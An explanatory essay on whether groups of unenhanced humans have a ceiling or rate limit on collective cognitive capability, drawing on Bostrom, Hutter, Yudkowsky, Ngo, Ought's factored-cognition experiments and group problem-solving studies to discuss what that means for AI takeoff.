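# Upper limits on what humans can do together, and what they mean for AI takeoff

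## What would it mean for human collective capability to have an upper limit?

Human collective capability is what a group of people can achieve together on cognitive work, which includes science, engineering, planning and anything else people do mainly by thinking. Groups regularly do things that no member could do alone, such as designing an airliner or running a hospital. Better organisation has raised what groups can do and may well raise it further. An upper limit would be the point beyond which people with the brains they have now could not improve, however they rearranged their teams, institutions and working methods.

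Interest in that limit comes partly from artificial intelligence. Developers are trying to build AI systems that match and then exceed human thinking, and what happens next depends a good deal on which humans the systems match or exceed. A system could outdo any single person and still fall well short of a large university, which may itself fall well short of what the same people could do if they were better organised. Few published works try to estimate that last level of capability. Most of the evidence comes from neighbouring subjects: the theory of computation, experiments on groups, the economics of research, and models of how fast AI could improve.

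### What a limit could be a limit on

"More capable" can mean several things. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of a baker, who might improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. Similarly, a group that does cognitive work might improve by working faster, doing more work across a wider range of tasks, or improving its best answer to one hard problem.

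A change that improves one of these may do little for the others. According to the same notes, a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a single fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. But those ten people could look up ten different facts in roughly the time one person needs for one. The extra people multiply the amount of work done but barely increase the speed. If the question is so obscure that none of the ten would recognise the answer, they don't improve the quality either.

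Organisations can even be slower than their members. When someone steals chewing gum from a branch of the American retailer Target, the company reacts at the speed of the one employee who tries to stop the thief. Any extra intelligence Target has as a company went into the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, which may have taken months or years to develop.

One kind of limit is a ceiling, a level of collective capability that unenhanced people could not exceed however they were organised. A choir, for example, cannot reach a higher note than its highest soprano can sing, however good the conductor is.

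Diminishing returns, where each addition helps less than the one before, are a weaker constraint than an upper limit. Suppose each proofreader of a book catches half of the errors that earlier readers missed. If the book starts with 100 errors, the first reader finds 50, the second 25, and the seventh fewer than one on average. Here the total also levels off, because there are only 100 errors to find. But diminishing returns do not always lead to a ceiling. If a group's output grew with the square root of its size, each new member would add less than the last, but quadrupling the group would still double its output, however large the group became.

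A rate limit is a bound on how fast a group can work or improve. Hiring more bakers does not make bread dough rise faster, although given enough days a bakery can make any number of loaves. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom called human brain power "arguably" the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. This claim about pace could be true even if nothing were permanently beyond human reach. For comparisons with AI, pace may matter more than any ceiling. If an AI system achieved in two years what would take people two centuries, their ability to get there eventually would hardly help them.

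The ceiling also depends on how much time people have to reorganise. The short-run ceiling is the most that people could achieve with their current training if someone reorganised them within a few years. Over several generations, a society can also educate people differently and invent new institutions, so its long-run ceiling, if it has one, is at least as high and possibly far higher.

### What "unenhanced" allows

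Cognitive enhancement means changing the brain's own abilities with drugs, genetic selection or editing, or implants. An unenhanced group uses none of these, but it can still have better schools, laws and management, as well as libraries and computers, which affect what people know and how they work together.

The boundary between enhancing people and improving their living conditions is a convention, and Bostrom draws it differently. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, gives his list of ways to raise intelligence, which puts public health and diet under cognitive enhancement, along with drugs and genetics, and lists networks and organisations separately. He had some reason to include diet, since good nutrition helps children's brains develop. On the narrower definition of enhancement, though, good food is an ordinary condition of life, like schooling, so a country that fed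 all its children properly would raise its collective capability without enhancing anyone.

AI assistance is much harder to classify. Formally it is a tool, because it doesn't change the user's brain. A spreadsheet is clearly a tool, but an AI system that does an entire job from a one-line request is less clearly one, and it is hard to say where between the two the person stops being the one who does the work. Such cases already exist. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists recent AI achievements that include translating a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks and producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. People asked for that work and presumably chose what to ask for, but it is unclear how much of it counts as their own capability.

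An upper limit on human capability is only meaningful for a fixed set of tools, and somebody has to decide which tools to include. Genewein and colleagues observe that if every tool counted, humans could hypothetically match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task. The limit on human capability would then be the same as the limit on AI, so comparing the two would tell us nothing. The same group of people may have very different limits depending on whether they have pencils, search engines or today's AI systems.

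### Takeoff, and the forms superintelligence could take

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Human groups could reorganise a great deal during a slow takeoff, but they would have almost no time to do so during a fast one.

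These durations are clear, but it is less clear when a takeoff begins and ends. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, calls the criteria for a takeoff having occurred "generally ambiguous" and reports an alternative from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, based on economic output. A takeoff is slow in his sense if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be an extraordinary boom. It could also be over within a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate, so two writers who both predict a slow takeoff may be predicting different things.

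The usual endpoint of a takeoff is superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. Bostrom distinguished three forms of it:

- A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Digital hardware makes this conceivable, since its components run far faster than neurons.
- A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It is strongest on tasks that divide into parts which can proceed side by side, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better.
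- A *quality* superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice, without necessarily being faster. Bostrom's analogy is the gap between humans and other animals.

Without cognitive enhancement, a human group can improve only by recruiting people and organizing them better. It cannot make anyone's neurons fire faster or give its members a faculty that human brains lack. Perhaps the central dispute about the ceiling is whether better organization can substitute for higher-quality intelligence.

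*Superintelligence 5* suggests that "collective" may be a different sort of category from "speed" and "quality", since combining minds looks like a means of being faster or better, while speed and quality are ways of being better. On this view, a sufficiently fast single mind could do anything a comparable collective does, and would lose less to communication. The piece mentions one possible exception, the variety of knowledge and approaches that groups often have, but mostly discounts it because a fast mind could try different approaches one after another. That reply is weaker for human groups, whose members have spent decades acquiring different expertise and cannot quickly replace it with another kind.

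Bostrom thought that the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is immediately good at, but share the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. Similarly, people may be able to achieve anything a superintelligence can, but possibly only by building one, which is the AI loophole again.

### Measuring AI against groups of people

Bostrom's chart of a takeoff has one line for the capability of a representative adult with the information and tools available in developed countries, and a higher line for the combined capability of human civilisation. He drew both at their 2014 level. "Crossover" lies between them and is the point after which the system's own work, rather than work by outsiders, drives most of its further improvement. Strong superintelligence lies above both lines.

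Both the individual and the collective line are useful. People improve AI in laboratories and across whole research fields, so a system that equals one researcher adds roughly one researcher to a field of thousands. AI's contribution begins to dominate only when it rivals the group. The individual line would also be too easy to pass, since large companies and present-day humanity already far exceed any one person across most kinds of work. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, a wiki entry that follows Bostrom's book, avoids this by requiring performance that "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", which rules out existing organisations. The word "current" matters because Bostrom tied the threshold to the early twenty-first century. He remarked that humanity today could count as approaching superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages.

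A human group is harder to use as a standard of comparison than a single person, because one has to decide how many people are in it, how skilled and well coordinated they are, how long they get, and what they may use. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) makes a related point about AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI of about human level). It argues that AGI has no agreed definition, and that anyone who asks whether machines match or surpass human intelligence must first specify what counts as human intelligence.

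Genewein and colleagues define an AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and an ASI, or artificial superintelligence, as one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. To make the ASI definition concrete, they describe a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The group works on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and cultural resources, such as textbooks, available in 2010. An ASI must reliably do better than this group and finish perhaps ten or more times faster, in about a year or less.

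The definition freezes the technology because better tools and education keep raising what humans can do, which would also raise the bar. With a 2010 cut-off, the experts have computers and the web but not modern AI. They could still invent new tools during their ten years, so the definition also depends on the authors' judgement that such a group could not build a superintelligence in that time and have it solve the problem. That judgement seems reasonable for a group starting in 2010, but it would be harder to defend with a later cut-off.

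The group is also idealised. In a footnote, Genewein and colleagues define "collective" as the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or through a team of the optimal size. That comes close to a definition of the ceiling, at least for a fixed period and a fixed set of tools. Nobody has assembled such a group, so researchers can't test an AI system against it directly. They would have to estimate the group's performance from what real, much less orderly groups have done.

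Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that needs no cut-off date, though they keep the 2010 version. Under the alternative, AI would count as superintelligent once it performed virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of humans. This bar could be much higher, because people might use AI to amplify their own abilities far into the superhuman range and still have something to add.

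In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) defines levels of AGI by how long human experts get to work on a task. A *t*-AGI does better than most human experts at most kinds of cognitive work when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at answering questions about a short passage of text, a one-hour AGI at problem sets and most white-collar tasks, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects or making new scientific discoveries. For superhuman systems, Ngo adds a number of people. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* humans who work together on a task for time *t*. When he thinks about superintelligence, he typically has in mind a (one year, eight billion)-AGI.

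Readers of Ngo's post raised two objections that apply to any measure of this kind. One was that the time limit doesn't count preparation. The physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second, but only because of intuitions he had built up over many years. The other was that a person needs more than a year to become a surgeon or learn higher mathematics from scratch. Ngo treats one year as enough for basically everything, since longer projects nearly always break down into subtasks. Genewein and colleagues partly address these objections by specifying that the people are experts and giving them a decade.

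Which bar is higher depends on the problem. If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, the DeepMind group puts in 300,000 person-years of work over a decade. Ngo's eight billion people put in eight billion person-years in a single year, more than 25,000 times as much. If extra people keep adding something useful, Ngo's bar is far higher. But if a problem can absorb only a few thousand people, and solving it takes several two-year steps that must be done in sequence, the experts could finish it in their decade, while all of humanity could not finish it in one year.

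## Could enough ordinary people, well organised, solve any problem a greater mind could?

Ngo's yardstick gives eight billion people one year. Suppose instead that they had as long as they liked and were perfectly organised. Would any problem that a greater mind could solve still be out of their reach? An argument from the theory of computation gives the answer no. It has three premises:

1. Whatever a mind does when it solves a problem, it is carrying out a computation.
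2. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computation by following its rules one step at a time.
3. An organised group can divide the steps among its members and hand its notes to the next generation, so the work can outgrow one person's memory and outlast one person's life.

If all three hold, a large enough group could carry out the same computation as the greater mind and reach the same answer. The group could therefore solve any problem the greater mind could, though some problems might be too hard for both.

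The claim that every mind computes is an assumption about physics. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) adopts a strong form of it, assuming that a Turing machine could calculate everything in nature, including human minds. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Hutter doesn't try to prove the assumption, but it holds for any AI that runs on a computer, because such a system is already a computation.

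The claim about pencil and paper is easier to accept. To carry out one step of a Turing machine, a person looks at a symbol, finds the matching rule and writes another symbol, which is less demanding than long division. People can also share the work. Observatories employed rooms full of clerks to do long calculations well before electronic computers existed.

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall gives a version of the argument in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*. He separates two things that people call intelligence. One is IQ, which stays fairly stable over a person's life. The other is the knowledge and sophistication of the scientific community, which has grown enormously since Galileo although the average scientist is probably no cleverer. Hall expects a self-improving AI to grow as the scientific community does, only faster. He argues that anyone who disagrees has to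 believe in a form of intelligence that people could write as a computer program but that no arrangement of people, running at any speed, could simulate. He thinks no such intelligence exists, since the scientific community can simulate a Turing machine.

Hall's example is a robot whose head contains the equivalent of 100,000 capable humans, all running at 100 times normal speed. In one year it would do what a community of 100,000 does in a century. Hall would call that a hyperhuman intellect, but he doesn't think it would understand anything that those humans couldn't "given enough centuries". In his view, AI speeds up human progress without changing its course.

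### How long the crowd would take

A rough calculation shows how much the dates matter. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic. Suppose the greater mind needs only 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 8 billion people each do one a second without sleeping, making mistakes or losing time passing results around. These inputs are all illustrative, and most favour the crowd.

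Together the people do 8 billion operations a second, so they need 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours, to work through one second of the mind's thought. One year of its thought takes them 125,000 years, roughly 25 times as long as people have had writing. Less generous inputs make it worse:

| Illustrative assumption | One second of thought | One year of thought |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 35 hours | 125,000 years |
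| People work 8 hours a day | 4 days | 375,000 years |
| The mind needs 10¹⁶ operations a second | 14 days | 1.25 million years |
| Each operation takes a person a minute | 87 days | 7.5 million years |

More people would help only if they could work in parallel. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) calls the number of events that must happen one after another "serial causal depth". Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so a brain takes at most about 100 sequential steps in that time, each with a vast amount of parallel activity that a crowd could divide among its members. A computer chip can perform billions of sequential steps a second. If a mind made full use of a billion of them, people doing one step a second would need about 32 years to follow one second of its thought, however many of them there were.

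So the argument removes the ceiling and leaves a severe rate limit.

Nobody would organise eight billion people this way. The scheme uses each of them for one operation a second, when by Hutter's lower figure every brain already does 10¹⁵. If a group could turn all of that activity towards one problem, humanity would have 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second, 8 billion times as many as the imaginary mind. Real groups fall somewhere in this range, and better organisation can move them up it.

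Humans working together are clearly far below the limit of what their combined brainpower could achieve. Yudkowsky estimates that the whole species performs about 10²⁶ operations a second. John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the twentieth century, had a brain not visibly much larger than average, so the potential of all that brainpower would be at least that of seven billion telepathic von Neumanns. Our civilisation seems to fall well short of that. People sleep, spend years in school learning what others already know, and have to share their thoughts through speech.

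### Following the rules without understanding them

Hall moves rather quickly from what people could simulate to what they could understand. Yudkowsky thinks someone could simulate a mind without understanding what that mind understands. Some people will probably never understand linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. If one of them were immortal and never got bored, they could use an endless paper tape to simulate, by hand, a machine that simulates von Neumann. The tape would then contain a mind that understood linear algebra, but the person writing on it still wouldn't understand it. Yudkowsky adds that an immortal mouse could also do this, as could most complex systems, so the ability to do it is little evidence of how capable a thinker is.

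In a stronger version of the universality argument, the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they could in principle understand anything that can be explained. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* has a similar "General Intelligence Theorem", on which any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so the novel's future has fast minds but no superintelligent ones. Yudkowsky concedes that all the future technologies we can imagine do seem to be within the grasp of human abstraction, but he doesn't count this as strong evidence for the argument. The evidence does seem weak, since we would have trouble imagining a technology whose principles we couldn't grasp.

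How much this matters depends on what the group is for. If we judge a group's capability by its results, a crowd that works out a cure for a disease on paper has succeeded, even if no one in it can explain why the cure works.

A bigger problem is that the crowd needs to have the greater mind's program. The premises guarantee that people can execute any set of rules, but not that they can find the right one. They could try every possible program, but there are more programs of just 300 binary digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. They could also do research until they worked out how to write the program, which is what AI developers are doing now. Once they had it, they would have built a superintelligence out of people and paper, which is the AI loophole again.

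### Why Yudkowsky puts quantity last

Yudkowsky himself thinks more minds are a poor substitute for better ones, a view he summarises as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality". Given a fixed amount of computing power, he would prefer larger or faster minds to more of them, and better-designed minds to either.

Yudkowsky was arguing with the economist Robin Hanson, who had modelled a future economy of "ems", software copies of human brains that their owners can duplicate at will. The main change in Hanson's model is that there are many more workers of human quality. Yudkowsky thought this left out nearly everything interesting. Hanson replied that omitting a factor from a model doesn't mean he considers it negligible. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Hanson had the advantage of plentiful data on human minds, while there is almost none on minds that are larger or better designed.

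Yudkowsky's case for brain size over the number of brains rests on the fact that splitting a processor into ten parts with narrow links between them never improves its performance, and makes it much worse at many problems. Similarly, he expects little from ten times as many researchers with brains one-fifth the size, even though total brain volume would double. He expects much more from researchers with four times the brain size than from four times as many researchers. He admits in a footnote to "considerable handwaving" here.

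The fact about processors is sound, but it holds total computing power fixed. It implies that one brain beats the same brain split into pieces. Humanity is billions of whole brains, so the fact favours a greater mind only if that mind has something like humanity's total computing power. A mind with far less could still win, but only through speed or better algorithms. The fact also assumes that the original processor runs the best available program. People's thinking is full of mistakes and blind spots that a second person can catch, so two people may do better than a single mind with twice the computing power but the same blind spots as one of them.

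On *speed*, Yudkowsky argues, much like the reading-group notes, that a fast processor can always replace several slow ones, but the reverse isn't always true. He also cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against a team of thousands.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that thinking faster doesn't help much if the thinker has to wait for something else. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time, but progress in theoretical mathematics is limited almost entirely by human thought. He suspects that most fields are closer to mathematics, because most laboratories shut down at night so that researchers can sleep. If equipment were the bottleneck, they would presumably find a way to keep it running overnight.

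That leaves *quality*. His main example is that no number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual output. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he attributes most of the difference in output to better "algorithms", the way the brain processes information. He sees the same pattern in computing, where modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer usually work better than ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one.

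### Does language break the comparison with chimpanzees?

However, humans differ from chimpanzees in more than individual intelligence. There are far more of us, and we can talk and write. People landed on the Moon using knowledge that others had accumulated over centuries. A single human raised without language or teachers might not look so impressive next to a chimpanzee. If most of the gap comes from pooling knowledge, the example supports the power of groups rather than undermining it.

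Yudkowsky argues both sides of this question at length. He first replies that communication wouldn't be enough. He thinks that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. That is plausible, but it is a thought experiment, and nobody knows how much people's ability to think abstractly depends on growing up with language.

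Humans may have barely begun to gain from better communication. Perfect copying of skills between people, which AI systems might manage, could be as far beyond speech as speech is beyond grunting. On the other hand, passing on even a little knowledge may bring most of the benefit. Yudkowsky imagines that a thousand beings who pass on 1% of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, while a thousand who pass on everything might still lose to a hundred million who pass on 1%. But he also asks why printing seemed to bring bigger gains than speech or writing had, if language was a threshold that humans could cross only once.

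He concludes that our ancestors probably crossed some important thresholds, but that it would be odd for such a young species to have crossed them all already.

The chimpanzee example shows that numbers can't always make up for quality, but not that people stand to a superintelligence as chimpanzees stand to people. Humans can write down a procedure, teach it to strangers and check whether they followed it. Chimpanzees can't, so the pencil-and-paper argument doesn't apply to a troop of them unless somebody else organises them. Language gives human groups a way to carry out any computation, although, as the arithmetic above shows, it may be hopelessly slow.

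### Dividing a problem among people who can think

Most real collaboration lies between blind rule-following and a single mind that sees everything. People divide a problem into parts, and each person uses their own judgement on their part. Paul Christiano's thought experiment HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", takes this to its limit.

Imagine a person, Hugh, who has to answer a hard question and has a machine that will answer any other question he types in. The machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he had such a machine. In effect, then, Hugh can consult copies of himself, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on. Each copy does only a modest amount of thinking. If each one passes on ten smaller questions and the process stops after six rounds, there are 1,111,111 copies at work. If every copy gets an hour, the top-level Hugh has his answer within seven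 hours, and it draws on more than a million hours of thought. (The numbers are illustrative, as HCH itself has no fixed size.)

Christiano devised HCH for work on AI safety, as a way of specifying what a person would conclude after far more reflection than anyone has time for. It also bears on the ceiling, because all the copies have the same ordinary intelligence. If a big enough tree of them could solve any problem, organisation could substitute for quality of mind. The tree would also work much faster than the crowd with pencils, since each copy uses a whole brain.

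The answer depends on the factored cognition hypothesis. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, state it loosely as the idea that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly breaking them into self-contained sub-tasks that are easier than the original. The sub-tasks must be so self-contained that someone should be able to do their part of a hard physics problem without seeing the problem or even knowing that it is about physics. Ordinary teams almost never work like this, because everyone knows what the project is.

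In the limit, the hypothesis must hold for any computable problem, since people can always divide a computation into single operations. But working one operation at a time leads back to the 125,000 years. The interesting claim is that people can divide a problem into much larger pieces, each of which makes good use of a person's intelligence, without anyone understanding the whole.

### What happened when people tried it

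The research organisation Ought (2018) built two web apps to try this with volunteers. In Mosaic, people had to work in a tree of questions and sub-questions, like a small HCH, while Relay let them decide how to divide the work.

In Relay, volunteers took turns at programming puzzles that needed some mathematical insight. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before someone new took over. Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. They spent an average of 72 minutes on each puzzle, and Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The comparison is rough, because the time was spread unevenly and only 25 of the puzzles had more than five players.

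The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a single wrong line of code. The program was too complicated for anyone to find the error in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that had no clear next step and sometimes took the entire turn to read. The work went better when an earlier player had left a well-defined job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could do without understanding the rest.

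Goldhaber and Evans are cautious in their conclusions because the players were inexperienced, there was no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and teams might learn to divide problems better with practice. Relay is also a chain, which suits this kind of work less well than a tree does.

In a later experiment, people had the easier job of checking an answer rather than producing one. Ought (2020) had experts read Roger Ebert's film reviews and write claims about them that were almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The experts then built an argument for each claim, including the false ones, from smaller claims and short quotations. Other experts added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole claim counted as false.

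The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 individual judgements. When people saw only the claim, they were guessing, and the method classified 55% of the claims correctly. Its accuracy rose to 65% with simpler arguments and 69% with the fullest ones. With the fullest arguments, it accepted one false claim but recognised only 10 of the 24 true ones.

Even these figures are too favourable, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the results. Under two other settings, the accuracy of the fullest arguments fell to 59% and 55%, while calling every claim false would have scored 51%. The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and the data don't show whether the fuller arguments were really better than the simpler ones.

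The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. Quotations in which the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats" seemed to support this, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Anyone who read the entire review could tell from hints scattered through it, but no short quotation could correct the impression. In another review, a paragraph about a decent woman suffering one indignity after another made the film sound good, although no single sentence in it revealed much about the film's quality.

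These are small examples of a general objection to factored cognition, that some insights require one person to hold many things in mind at once. If so, when the material is divided, nobody sees enough of it to notice the pattern. People can divide some problems well, as assembly lines show. But to solve every problem this way, they would have to be able to divide every part of it, and one part that can't be divided could block the whole solution.

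Ought expected larger trees to cope better with scattered evidence. That may be right, and the history of science offers some support. Students now learn in a term what took researchers generations to discover, because others have condensed the results into concepts that one person can understand. A tree of people might do the same, with those at the bottom developing ideas that make the insight at the top simple enough for one person to grasp.

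Larger trees also give errors more chances to spread. Suppose one in 10,000 of the tree's 1,111,111 copies returns a wrong but very persuasive answer. That makes about 111 such answers, and the more convincing ones tend to travel further up the tree, even if every copy is honest and doing its best.

The experiments were too small to settle any of this. A reader of *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* called them not very conclusive and couldn't find any later results. By the time of *AMA Ought*, an online question-and-answer session, Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant, as part of its safety work.

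### How much room is there above us?

All of this would matter less if no mind could be much greater than ours. Hutter uses games to raise this possibility. In a world of only noughts and crosses, a bright child could play perfectly, and no superintelligence could do better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end would take an impractical amount of computing. Perfect play in chess is therefore an upper bound that players can keep approaching but that nobody reaches.

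Hutter thinks general intelligence may be like chess. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The mathematical version gives each agent a score between zero and one, based on its expected performance across all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. An idealised agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems could only approach it.

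An upper bound on intelligence would also limit human groups, but we can't conclude much from it until we know how close humans already are. If we are near the top, AI could be faster and better informed than people without being much wiser, and Hall's picture of the same curve with different dates would be about right. Hutter doubts that we are near the top, though he says he can't rule it out. He sees no good argument that humans should be close to the limit even for biological creatures. Even a small gap in score might not be reassuring, since a tiny advantage can decide a competition.

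Hutter also considers a society that adds members without any individual becoming cleverer. It could make more inventions per year, and if we think of it as a single organism, its intelligence might increase dramatically, though he isn't confident that it would. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but it isn't obvious that this continues at any size, and he sees no clear tendency for people to make more intelligent decisions when more of them take part.

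## How far do groups outperform their best member?

Hutter may have seen no clear pattern because whether a group outperforms its best member depends so much on the task. A quiz team usually beats its best player because its members know different subjects. But a committee of novelists probably wouldn't write a better novel than the best of them would alone.

What differs is how people's contributions combine. Woolley, Aggarwal and Malone (2015), in *Collective intelligence in teams and organizations*, distinguish additive, compensatory and conjunctive tasks, and other psychologists use longer lists. For cognitive work, four cases cover most of what groups do:

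- *Adding up.* Everyone's output counts towards a total. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one.
- *Averaging.* Everyone estimates the same thing, and the group takes the mean.
- *Picking the best answer.* Everyone makes a suggestion, and the group keeps one.
- *Forming one coherent plan.* All the parts have to fit together, as in a chess game or a military campaign.

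A group's advantage over its best member is clearest when contributions add up. A firm with a thousand accountants can prepare far more tax returns than the best accountant alive. The total has no fixed limit, although coordination takes up some of everyone's time. However, having more accountants doesn't make any single return better than the best of them could make it. Specialisation also widens the range of work a group can do, which is why a hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any doctor in it.

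### Why averaging stops helping

Averaging several people's estimates can give a more accurate answer. Suppose each person's estimate of some quantity misses the truth by a random amount, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) of σ. If the errors are independent, overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel, and the typical error of the average falls to σ/√n for *n* people, or σ/10 for a hundred people.

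In practice people make many of the same mistakes, because they read the same news and went to similar schools. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The variance of the average, which is the square of its typical error, contains *n* individual variances of σ² and *n*(*n*−1) shared terms of ρσ², all divided by *n*²:

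variance of the mean = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n*−1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[(1−ρ)/*n* + ρ]

As the crowd grows, (1−ρ)/*n* shrinks towards zero but ρ doesn't change. With a correlation of 0.25, the variance never falls below a quarter of σ², so even a crowd of eight billion can't get its typical error below half an individual's, which four people with independent errors would achieve.

This ceiling depends on how much error the members share, and organisation can raise it. A group may lower the correlation between its members' errors by recruiting people with different backgrounds, or by having them write down their estimates before they talk. At a correlation of 0.04, the group's typical error could fall to a fifth of an individual's, though errors that all humans share would remain.

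A group average with half the typical person's error can still be less accurate than the best member. If one person's errors are a third the size of everyone else's, the group would do better to use her estimate than the average. In a study by Kate Gordon (1924), which AI Impacts includes in its survey, people judged weights. The group averages were more accurate than individual estimates, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. Members of such a group don't need to meet or talk, since the gain comes only from averaging their estimates.

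### How good is the best of a billion?

Picking the best answer has a different limit. If a skill follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, the best of *n* people will score roughly at the level that only one person in *n* exceeds. The curve's tail thins out fast, in proportion to e^(−z²/2) at *z* standard deviations above the mean, so the best person's lead over the average grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of *n*.

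| People | Error of the average, independent errors | Error of the average, correlation 0.25 | Best person, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 32% | 57% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 50% | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 50% | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 0.003% | 50% | 6.1 |

These are worked illustrations, and the errors are percentages of one person's typical error. Going from a million people to a billion raises the best member by about 1.2 standard deviations, less than the gap between a randomly chosen person and the best of ten. The formula has no upper limit, but returns diminish severely, and in practice the size of the population sets a limit.

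The assumption that skill follows a bell curve may be a poor one for some kinds of achievement. A few scientists and composers produce far more than we would expect if output were normally distributed. If skill varies in the same way, the best of a billion people would be much further ahead of the best of a million than a bell curve implies.

To pick the best answer its members suggest, a group has to recognise it. This is easy with a crossword clue and much harder with a business strategy. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol (move 37 of their second game) that commentators at first took for a mistake, but it turned out to be very strong. If someone on a committee of Go players had suggested it, the others would probably have talked them out of it.

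### Puzzles in the laboratory

The psychologist Marjorie Shaw (1932) ran an early and much-cited experiment on group problem-solving. She split a social psychology class into 21 students who worked alone and five groups of four, and gave them all the same three puzzles. In one, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. The groups solved 8 of their 15 puzzles (53%), while the students who worked alone solved 5 of their 63 (8%).

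The advantage of groups over individuals on these puzzles is less impressive than it looks. Lorge and Solomon pointed out in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (1955) that a group of four has four chances of containing someone who can solve the puzzle. If a person working alone succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of four people will succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. Three of 21 individuals solved one river-crossing puzzle, so the formula predicts that 46% of groups would solve it, and three of the five groups did. For the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs, the predicted success rate was 33% and the actual rate was 40%.

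The formula fails for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which three groups solved but no individual did. Lorge and Solomon suggested that the puzzles had two stages, and that one member could supply the first insight and another the second. Shaw's records of another puzzle give this some support, since 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong and none of the groups did. The two-stage model reproduces the groups' results quite well, but partly because Lorge and Solomon had to guess how many people could manage each stage and picked numbers that fitted the results.

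Twenty people working in groups produced eight solutions, while 21 people working alone produced five. Putting a room of students into groups would therefore have helped a bit if the aim had been to solve as many puzzles as possible.

Groups did seem to be good at catching errors. Shaw also set problems that nobody solved. AI Impacts notes that most of the suggestions people rejected while working on them were wrong, and that people usually rejected someone else's suggestion rather than their own.

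Donald Taylor and William Faust (1952) had students play Twenty Questions alone, in pairs or in groups of four. Groups did better than individuals, but according to AI Impacts, groups of four did no better than pairs. Groups also used more working time in total, because each minute of play occupied two or four people.

The fairest test compares a group with the best of the same number of people working separately. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) did this in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*. Players had to work out which letter stood for which digit by proposing sums in letters and seeing the answers, also in letters. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer attempts than the best of an equal number of individuals, a gain that picking the best person could not have produced.

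Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Scientific American, which put the number of students at 760, reported that pairs did no better than two people working separately.

### Are some groups good at everything?

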